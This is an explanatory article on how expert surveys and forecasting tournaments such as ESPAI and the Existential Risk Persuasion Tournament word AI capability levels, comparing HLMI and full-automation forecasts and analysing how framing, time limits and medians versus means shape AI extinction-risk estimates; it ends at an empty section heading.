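# How surveys and forecasting tournaments word AI capability levels, and what the wording does to risk estimates

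## What a question about AI catastrophe has to specify

Since 2016, surveys and forecasting tournaments have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. Their answers vary widely, even when the question is the same. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered one such question gave probabilities from 0% to 100%. Some of the variation in answers comes from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Some may also come from the questions, because the danger depends on what the AI can do, and question writers specify this differently or not at all.

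Much of the evidence comes from two projects. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In the summer of 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered (17%). In October 2023 they wrote to every author at six venues whose address they could find, offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 answered (15%). AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874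 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. That sample probably includes too few staff of the frontier AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Few respondents see the whole questionnaire because the software assigns many of the questions, and alternative wordings of them, at random. When two groups answer differently, the wording is therefore the most likely cause.

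The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was much longer, running from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the number of participants as 169. Some were experts in fields such as AI or biological risk, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an accurate record on short-range forecasting questions. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Grace and colleagues cite 88 superforecasters for the AI extinction question alone, so the two numbers have probably been swapped.) Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams, writing out their reasons as they went. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant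 remembers a team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and a reader cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100 because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, nobody could collect a prize afterwards. Most of the tournament's prize money therefore went to arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of intermediate steps, and correct guesses about other people's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had proposed scoring such guesses, a method it called reciprocal scoring, for questions that no outcome will settle in time. Forecasters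 predict each other's judgments and earn more the closer they come. When a question doesn't describe the AI, this rewards them for guessing which system the others have in mind. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on those, so the short-range record gives little help in deciding whose long-range numbers to trust.

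### Five elements of a risk question

Nearly every ESPAI respondent answers a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asks them to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five kinds of overall impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

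A question about AI catastrophe has to specify, among other things, which AI system it is about. This question specifies HLMI and defines it. Other ESPAI questions refer only to "future AI advances", so each reader has to decide what system that means.

A question also has to specify whether respondents should assume the system exists. In this question they should, so a researcher who thinks HLMI will never arrive still has to picture a world that contains it. Without that instruction, the same researcher could reasonably give an answer near zero.

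A question also has to specify the harmful outcome. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear which outcomes respondents imagine. Some respondents mention risks other than extinction in their written comments.

The question has no time limit beyond "in the long run". One version of ESPAI's separate extinction question adds a limit of 100 years. The risk within a century cannot exceed the risk over all time, so a consistent respondent would not give a higher probability with the limit than without it.

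Finally, the question has to specify the form of the answer. Giving five numbers that must add to 100% is a different task from giving one free number or ticking a range. The form can also change what the number means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel described in its *Introducing LEAP* would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average prediction was 23%. The Institute first reported that figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the description after a reader objected.

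What follows focuses on which AI system a question means and what it assumes about that system's existence. The outcome, time limit and answer form matter mainly because they need to stay constant; if they change along with the capability level, a comparison is hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event whose organisers borrowed an ESPAI extinction question, added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and offered ranges instead of letting respondents give any number. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The added word may have contributed to the difference, but so may the ranges, the self-selected audience and the two years of AI progress in between, and the survey's design can't separate these effects. AI Impacts is cautious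 for the same reason about a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which reworded the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of that survey's data as not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional estimate is a probability of catastrophe given that AI of a stated level exists. An unconditional estimate is a probability of catastrophe by some date, and it also takes in the chance that nobody builds such AI. For any date T, the law of total probability connects the two:

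$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = \sum_{k} P(\text{level } k \text{ is the highest reached by } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{level } k \text{ is the highest reached by } T)$$

The levels must not overlap, so the formula uses "highest reached" instead of "reached". They must also cover every case, so the list needs a bottom level for a world in which AI stalls.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, agree about how dangerous AI would be at each of three capability levels and disagree only about which level AI will reach by 2100. The numbers in this example are invented.

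| Highest level reached by 2100 | Risk at that level (Ana and Ben agree) | Ana's chance of that level | Ben's chance of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with parts of jobs | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| AI can do most paid work | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| AI does every task better than people | 25% | 60% | 10% |

Ana's unconditional estimate is 0.25 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.60 × 25% = 16%. Ben's is 0.75 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 4%. A survey that asked only for the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would show a fourfold difference between them, even though they agree on the risk at every capability level. If they were asked to assume that AI will do every task better than people by 2100, both would answer 25%.

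Carla shares Ana's expectations about progress but puts the risk at the top level at 5% instead of 25%. Her unconditional estimate is 0.25% + 0.75% + 3% = 4%, the same as Ben's. But Ben thinks the most capable AI would be very dangerous and probably won't arrive this century, while Carla thinks it probably will arrive and would be fairly safe. Only a question with a stated capability level would reveal this difference.

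The formula also gives a rough check on consistency, because an unconditional estimate is a weighted average of the conditional ones and so cannot be higher than the highest of them. Surveys seldom include the estimates needed for an exact check. ESPAI's condition that HLMI "will at some point exist" has no date, and it includes worlds where AI goes far beyond HLMI. Conditional estimates also depend on timing, because AI that reaches a level in 2040 has sixty years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AI that reaches it in 2095 has five. And a catastrophe could itself halt development, in which case the highest level reached is partly a result of the catastrophe. Multiplying one survey's probability that HLMI arrives by another survey's risk given HLMI therefore gives a rough estimate at best.

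### Framing effects and interpretation differences

Ben's answer rose from 4% to 25% because he was asked a different question, which he answered correctly. A framing effect, by contrast, is a difference in answers caused by a change of wording that should matter less than it does, or not at all. ESPAI's questions about when HLMI will be feasible provide a clear example. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way. But in 2023, the answers to the fixed-years version put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the answers to the fixed-probabilities version put it 17 years away. Respondents were assigned to the versions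 at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

An interpretation difference arises when people imagine different systems while reading the same words. For example, Ben answers 4% if he reads "future AI advances" as whatever AI the century brings, and 25% if he reads it as AI that does everything better than people.

Even a careful definition with an explicit instruction attached can be read in two ways. ESPAI defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.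 Language models drafted most of that text and human researchers checked and revised it, so it is hard to know whose reading this was, but the reviewers left it in. If a good share of ESPAI respondents read the question in the same way, they gave dates for deployment, when AI Impacts meant to ask only about feasibility. The RAND text is not evidence that they did.

Random assignment can detect framing effects because it compares groups that differ only in what they read, but it cannot detect differences in interpretation because each group contains the full mix of interpretations. To find those differences, researchers have to ask people what they pictured. AI Impacts does some of this while writing its questions, by having test respondents talk aloud about what they think each one means. Researchers can also test indirectly, by comparing answers to a question that specifies a precise capability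 level with answers to a vague one. If different mental pictures of the AI produce much of the spread, answers to the precise question should be closer together.

### Medians and means

Published accounts of these surveys sometimes quote the median and sometimes the mean, and the choice can matter as much as the wording. Among the 1,321 answers to the 2023 ESPAI question about future AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

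Eleven invented answers show the gap between the mean and the median: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 75%. The median is the middle respondent's answer, 5%. The answers add up to 179, so the mean is 16.3%, and the two highest answers contribute 125 of that total. If those two respondents lowered their estimates to 25% each, the mean would drop to 9.5% and the median would stay at 5%. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, outliers can only be high, and they pull the mean up. A reader who trusted every respondent equally would arrive at the mean.

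The December 2024 answers are skewed in the same way. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, with answers as high as 100%. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3%. Between the two rounds, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was 47% in 2023, for this question alone, and 51% in 2024, for all three versions of the extinction question combined. People like round numbers, so there are probably few answers between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in responses is enough to move the median from one to the other.

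The difference between very low answers, such as 1% and one in a million, has little effect on the median or the mean. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and observes that correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. In the invented list, changing both answers of 1% to one in a million lowers the mean from 16.3% to 16.1%.

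## Tasks or occupations: two definitions of human-level AI

Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) get one of two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and the other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of FAOL was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. A question about risk could use either term as its capability level, so it matters whether respondents take them to mean the same machine.

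### The two definitions

The wording below comes from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Element | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines can do | "every task" | every occupation |
| Human help | None ("unaided machines") | None ("unaided machines") |
| Standard | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same |
| Exception | Ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member | The same, for occupations |
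| Possible or in use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about the world | Human science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Lead-in | None about particular jobs | Dates for four named occupations, then for one of the last jobs to become automatable |

"Unaided" means the machine must do the work without human help, so software that helps a radiologist work faster doesn't count. "Better and more cheaply" sets two requirements, and a robot that folds shirts perfectly at $50 a shirt fails the second. Under the feasibility instruction, respondents should ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

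An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates, and talks to families. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they do all of these, and fitting them together into a working day is one more task. On that reading, HLMI brings FAOL with it. The reverse is less certain, because some tasks belong to nobody's job. HLMI is therefore the more demanding of the two, if they differ at all, and FAOL should arrive at the same time or earlier. For any year *t*, someone who reads the definitions this way should hold that

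$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \geq P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

If every respondent satisfies this inequality, so does the average. The survey answers reverse it.

The designers also saw the two questions as closely related. Their report on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), called them "logically similar". The designers had adapted the HLMI definition from an earlier survey that asked about professions, and the last sentence of the FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task".

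### The dates

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

The 2016 counts include answers that AI Impacts would later have removed as invalid. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in their appendix. The original estimate was 122 years from 2016, which gives 2138. The 2017 abstract rounded this to 120 years, which probably explains the 2136. The table has no dates from the December 2024 round.

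At the 50% level, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. At the 10% level it is only 11, 21 and 10 years. The two levels look more alike as ratios. Counting from the survey year, FAOL was 3.5 to 4 times as far away as HLMI at both levels in 2022 and 2023, and 2 to 3 times as far in 2016. So respondents who get the FAOL question seem to use a longer timescale throughout, rather than adding a fixed delay to the HLMI date.

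Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI also went from 38 years away to 24, and the date for FAOL went from 142 years away to 93. Both distances shrank by a little over a third, so the FAOL group responded to the year's AI progress about as strongly as the HLMI group did, however it interpreted the question.

Because respondents were randomly assigned to the two groups, differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap has also appeared in three separate rounds, and in 2016 it appeared in both regions for which the 2017 paper gives both figures. Respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104, while those who had studied in North America said 74 and 169. One serious limit is that nobody answers both questions, so the design can't show whether a researcher who saw the two definitions side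 by side would still give different dates.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Half of the respondents fill in the years and half fill in the probabilities. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to the three points using the gamma distribution, which runs from zero upwards and has two adjustable parameters. It chooses the parameters that minimize the squared distances between the curve and the three probabilities. With only two parameters, the curve usually can't pass through all three points.

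The next step is to average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is respondent *i*'s fitted probability that the milestone is feasible by year *t*, the group forecast is

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the published 50% date is the year in which $\bar{F}(t)$ reaches 0.5. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 5%, 55% and 90% chance of being feasible by 2050. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2050, although none of the three gave 50% for that year.

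Averaging the dates would not work because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts coded in 2023 as 100 million years. The mean FAOL answer for a 50% chance was therefore about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Fewer than 1% of answers need to be "never" to produce a mean that large. When AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, a "never" answer only adds a zero to the average.

The fitting and averaging could have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much such choices affect the results. The simplest check is to look at the answers before any processing.

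| Raw answers, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Middle 70% of those answers | 7 to 50 years | 20 to 200 years |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Median chance at the longest horizon offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

The gap is already there. The last row is the most striking, because the FAOL group had ten more years to work with and still gave a fifth of the probability. (The horizons differ because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

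Adamczewski then changed the processing one step at a time. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three answers. This hardly changed the group forecast, even though the original fit had been very poor for more than 15% of respondents, sometimes missing one of their answers altogether. Measuring the fit differently also made little difference.

Taking the median of the individual probabilities instead of the mean had a larger effect, though the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The mean forecast doesn't reach an 80% chance of FAOL until 2843, because a minority of respondents who think it extremely remote keep the average low for centuries. The median forecast spans a narrower range of dates.

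In his histograms for 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A group forecast of about 50% around that time therefore reflects a split between people who are nearly sure FAOL will have happened and people who are nearly sure it won't have. The HLMI answers are also spread out, but they never divide so sharply. FAOL respondents may be reading the question in two different ways, or they may simply disagree about AI.

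Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and recommends combining them. Weighting them equally and using the median instead of the mean, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends this partly because of how the 2023 survey is cited. Of 20 citing works he looked at, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both and the rest gave neither, so readers who learn a date from this literature usually see only the earlier one. A combined date would fix that. But combining them makes sense only if the two groups of respondents were answering the same question. If they weren't, 2073 is not a forecast of any particular event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement.

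### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap. They say that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference would seem to be a framing effect. They mention two differences between the questions that might matter: the assumption about disruption and the lead-in about particular jobs. Their January 2024 preprint adds two possibilities, based on what they saw when testing the questions. People may include physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks, and they may read FAOL as requiring adoption.

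Only the HLMI group is told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. A FAOL respondent who expects a major war or a collapse of research funding can therefore give a later date.

The effect would have to be very large to explain the gap. When Adamczewski reran the published method, the probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL reached only 20% in 2051. If *d* is the chance that a disruption prevents full automation before about 2050, and nothing else separates the two questions, then 0.5 × (1 − *d*) = 0.2 and *d* is 60%. If a disruption would only delay progress, the chance would have to be higher still. It seems unlikely that AI researchers typically expect that. The same FAOL respondents, also answering without the assumption, thought truck driving would probably be automatable by around 2035, although a date that near leaves less time for a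 disruption.

This is the easiest explanation to test. AI Impacts could add the sentence to the FAOL question for a random half of the respondents who get that question. If the assumption matters, that half should give clearly earlier dates.

Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher will become fully automatable. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last, and estimate a date for that too. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach FAOL, whereas the HLMI group isn't asked these questions first.

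The answers about AI researchers suggest that the last-job question isn't the main cause of the gap. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found median estimates for that one occupation of 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The estimate for HLMI across all regions was 45 years, even though "every task" includes everything an AI researcher does. In 2023, respondents again put AI researchers later than HLMI, and this time they put surgeons later too. So much of the gap is present as soon as respondents consider a particular demanding job, before anyone asks them about the last one.

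Thinking about a particular case may also lead respondents to give later dates for tasks. In the 2023 round, they expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, but they expected HLMI in 24. Taken literally, this means machines would be able to do every task three years before they could do this one. The difference is small, and the mathematics question uses a different standard of feasibility (whether one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year). Still, people who answer the HLMI question don't seem to go through the hardest tasks they can think of.

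If that is right, the lead-in could be improving the FAOL answers. FAOL can't arrive before the last occupation becomes automatable, so a careful respondent ought to think about that occupation first. The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. Among respondents who filled in years, and with the most extreme answers trimmed, the average date for the last job moved about 32 years earlier and the date for FAOL about 38. The HLMI date moved by 12. The later FAOL date might then reflect more thought than the earlier HLMI date, which might be a quick impression.

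A test would need to vary the lead-in within both groups. Half of the FAOL group would get the question without a lead-in, and half of the HLMI group would first estimate dates for four tasks and name a task they expect to be among the last automated. If the lead-in explains the gap, removing it should move FAOL forecasts towards HLMI forecasts, and adding it should move HLMI forecasts towards FAOL forecasts.

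The word "task" may make respondents think of work that AI researchers test models on, such as translation or coding, while "occupation" may make them think of physical work. Respondents who think robotics is far behind would then give a later date for occupations.

The jobs that respondents named as the last to go are mostly not manual, however. In 2023 the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). The first figure may be inflated, since the respondents were AI researchers who had just read a question about AI researchers. But the forecast dates also suggest that respondents don't expect manual work to be automated last. In 2016, they expected machines to be able to perform surgery in 31 to 46 years, depending on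 region, much sooner than AI research. In 2023, they expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, sooner than HLMI. If they expect physical tasks to be feasible that soon, leaving such tasks out of HLMI can't easily account for a gap of 69 years. The main remaining uncertainty is cost, because the wiring question doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than an electrician.

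To test this, AI Impacts could add "including physical work" to both questions for some respondents and "considering only work done on a computer" for others. The gap should shrink in both versions if physical work causes it.

"Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy, so a respondent could easily overlook the instruction about feasibility and think about barriers to adoption, such as licensing rules, trade unions and customers who prefer a human. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues described FAOL as requiring deployment, which shows that this misreading is possible.

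The order of the occupations is evidence against this misreading. Respondents expected surgery, one of the most legally protected jobs, to become automatable well before AI research, where employers face almost no legal barriers and have strong reasons to adopt machines quickly. They also expected truck driving to become automatable early. The phrase "full automation of labor" might still encourage the misreading even if the names of single jobs don't, and the data can't rule that out.

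A good test would be to ask half of the FAOL group for two dates, one for when machines could do every occupation and one for when they do most of the work. Respondents could account for adoption delays in the second date, so they would have less reason to include them in the first. If the first date is much closer to the HLMI date than the other half's FAOL date is, adoption delays explain part of the gap between FAOL and HLMI.

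Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. A respondent might think that machines will do each part of a job well long before they can be trusted with the whole job, which includes knowing what to work on next and noticing when something has gone wrong. AI research is a useful comparison because it involves hardly any physical work. In 2023, respondents estimated that it would take 19 years for AI to be able to carry out a machine-learning study from a one-sentence research question and write it up well enough for a leading conference. They estimated 24 years for HLMI, and longer still for the job of AI researcher to become automatable. Part of the gap between the study and the job is justified, because producing an acceptable paper is a lower standard than doing the whole job better and more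 cheaply than people. But the gap also suggests that respondents see a job as more than its most visible product.

A survey could test what causes the gap by showing a random group both definitions on one page and asking for both dates. If most people give the same date for both, the original gap was a framing effect. If they keep the dates decades apart and can say why, they hold a view about work that the definitions don't account for, and AI Impacts has been measuring two different things.

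On present evidence, the disruption assumption and physical work look like minor causes at best. The lead-in and the idea that jobs are more than their tasks fit the data better, mainly because of the dates for AI researchers, and both could easily contribute. But this evidence comes from comparing questions that differ in several ways at once. AI Impacts has randomly assigned people to the two complete sets of questions, but it has not reported an experiment that changes one of these elements at a time.

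### What the gap means for risk estimates

The HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ in their dates. ESPAI includes a question about the long-run impact of HLMI but none about that of FAOL, so nobody knows whether respondents would consider a world with FAOL more dangerous than one with HLMI, less dangerous or equally dangerous. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2047 and one who expects FAOL in 2116 might agree about what happens afterwards.

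The dates do affect unconditional estimates, since these include the chance that the AI gets built in time. Adamczewski's rerun of the published method gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and a 50% chance of FAOL. Someone might think that AI of this kind carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that any catastrophe would follow at once, and that weaker AI carries no risk. Their estimate for 2110 would be 8% with the HLMI forecast and 5% with the FAOL forecast. For a date around 2050, the estimates would be roughly 5% and 2%. The 69-year gap between the forecasts therefore changes the risk estimate by less than a factor of two for 2110 and by a factor of about two and a half for around 2050.

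If people date HLMI early because they aren't picturing the hardest tasks, they may also picture a weaker machine than the definition describes when they estimate its risks. In 2016 the timing questions came before the question about HLMI's overall impact. If the later rounds kept that order, respondents in the FAOL group had already considered the automation of surgeons, AI researchers and finally every occupation before they reached the impact question. Comparing their answers on "extremely bad" outcomes with those of the HLMI group would show whether considering those occupations first changes the risk estimate as well as the date. The anonymised 2023 answers are public, so the comparison needs no new survey.

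## Four questions on extreme outcomes put to AI researchers

ESPAI has four questions about extremely bad outcomes, and only one of them specifies how capable the AI is. Every respondent gets that one, which is about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). At the end of the survey, each respondent also gets one of three questions about human extinction, picked at random. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the HLMI question and 95% answered their extinction question.

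Of the four questions, the 2016 survey had only the HLMI question. Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the question's levels of badness came to seem ambiguous, so she added two questions that mention extinction directly. AI Impacts added a version with a time limit in 2023.

### The AI in each question

The short names in the left-hand column are for convenience and don't appear in the survey.

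| Question | AI system | Assumed to exist? | Outcome | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI impact | HLMI | Yes | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None ("in the long run") | Five probabilities adding to 100% |
| General | "future AI advances" | No | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | One probability |
| Loss of control | "future advanced AI systems" | Unclear | The same, caused by "human inability to control" the AI | None | One probability |
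| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | No | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | One probability |

The full description of the outcome in the extinction questions is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The HLMI question sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum. Respondents judge the long-run impact, so they also have to consider the machines that follow HLMI, which many expect to be far more capable. In 2023, AI Impacts asked roughly a tenth of respondents how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Respondents following the same instructions may therefore be judging anything from machines slightly better than people to a superintelligence.

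"Future AI advances" could refer to very different levels of capability. A reader might think of a somewhat better chatbot that helps a terrorist design a virus, or of a machine that takes over from governments. A careful reader would consider every level AI might reach, but a hurried one would probably consider only the first that came to mind.

The loss-of-control question describes the AI as "advanced", which rules out the weakest systems, but it doesn't define the word. In October 2023, a researcher could have taken it to include GPT-4's successor, or only machines that outperform people at everything. The mention of control also suggests a system that acts on its own, since few people worry about losing control of a tool such as a translation program.

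The hundred-year question doesn't describe the AI either, but its time limit excludes systems that arrive after the hundred years are up. A respondent who expects HLMI in 2150 therefore has only weaker AI to consider, whereas an expected arrival in 2047 leaves about 75 years of HLMI and its successors.

### The results

The figures below come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers vary. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

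| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | SD | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI impact | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | 48% |
| HLMI impact | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 51% |
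| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |

In one place, Grace and colleagues describe the figures for the three extinction questions as shares of people who gave more than 10%, but their chart also counts answers of exactly 10%. The chart must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median would be above 10%.

### The effect of a time limit

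The general and hundred-year questions differ only in the time limit, so they make the cleanest comparison of the four. The mean is 1.8 percentage points lower with the limit, and consistency requires that it be no higher. Random assignment alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in eleven. The share of respondents giving at least 10% falls from 47% without the limit to 41% with it, which is harder to attribute to chance.

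The comparison also suggests what kind of AI respondents had in mind. At face value, 14.4 of the 16.2 points, or almost nine-tenths of the risk, falls within the next century. But in the same survey, the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% only in 2116. If respondents thought a catastrophe required AI at that level, and shared that forecast, the one-century limit should have removed much of the risk, perhaps as much as half. A reduction of one-ninth fits better with the HLMI forecast, which reached 50% in 2047, or with a belief that weaker AI is already dangerous.

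This is weak evidence. Given the sample sizes, anywhere from three-quarters to all of the risk could fall within the century. The people who fear AI most may also expect it soonest, and some respondents may have ignored the time limit.

### A narrower event with higher answers

The general question, about AI advances causing human extinction, covers every outcome in the loss-of-control question as well as others, such as extinction that AI could cause through deliberate misuse. Its probability should therefore be at least as high. But in both 2022 and 2023, the loss-of-control question had the higher mean and median. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

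Grace called the 2022 result weird and pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise. At the time this was a reasonable guess. The means differed by 4.8 points with fewer than 170 answers to each question, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The larger 2023 samples make it much less likely. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two random groups, is now

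$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321}+\frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the means differ by 3.2 points. Chance alone would produce that less than one time in a hundred, and it would also have to explain why the difference went the same way twice.

The medians make the difference look bigger than it is, as they did with the doubling between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The shares of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% were 51% and 47%.

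On the other hand, the difference in means probably understates the effect of the wording, because the loss-of-control answers should have been lower than the overall extinction answers, to allow for extinction caused by misuse. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If respondents attribute a quarter of the extinction risk to misuse, the loss-of-control mean should have been about 12%, and the wording raised it by about 7 points.

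AI Impacts' other suggested explanation in 2022 was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's picture of that kind of event. The general question leaves respondents to think of a way AI could end humanity, and some will think of none and answer close to zero. The loss-of-control question describes a familiar way this could happen.

The grammar may add to this. "Human inability to control" AI sounds like an established fact, so a reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only the chance that it leads to extinction. That conditional estimate would usually be higher. A small share of such readers would be enough to produce the result. If one respondent in ten read the question this way and answered 50%, while the rest answered as they would have for the general question, the mean would rise from 16.2% to 19.6%.

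The word "advanced" could also raise the answers through a real effect of the stated capability level. Readers of "future AI advances" may allow for AI stalling at a harmless level, while readers of "future advanced AI systems" may assume that powerful AI exists. The HLMI question is some evidence against a large effect, because it specifies a much higher level and still gets lower answers, but it also differs from the extinction questions in other ways.

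The named mechanism looks like the better explanation, since vivid detail is known to make people rate a narrower event as more likely than a broader one. But the two changes always appear together, so the data can't separate their effects. A survey could separate them with four versions of the question: the general question, one with "advanced AI systems" but no mention of control, one with loss of control but without "advanced", and the current loss-of-control question. If the 2,637 people who answered an extinction question in 2023 had been split equally among these versions, the standard error for the effect of each change would have been just under one point, so an effect of three points would have been easy to see.

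### A stated capability level with lower answers

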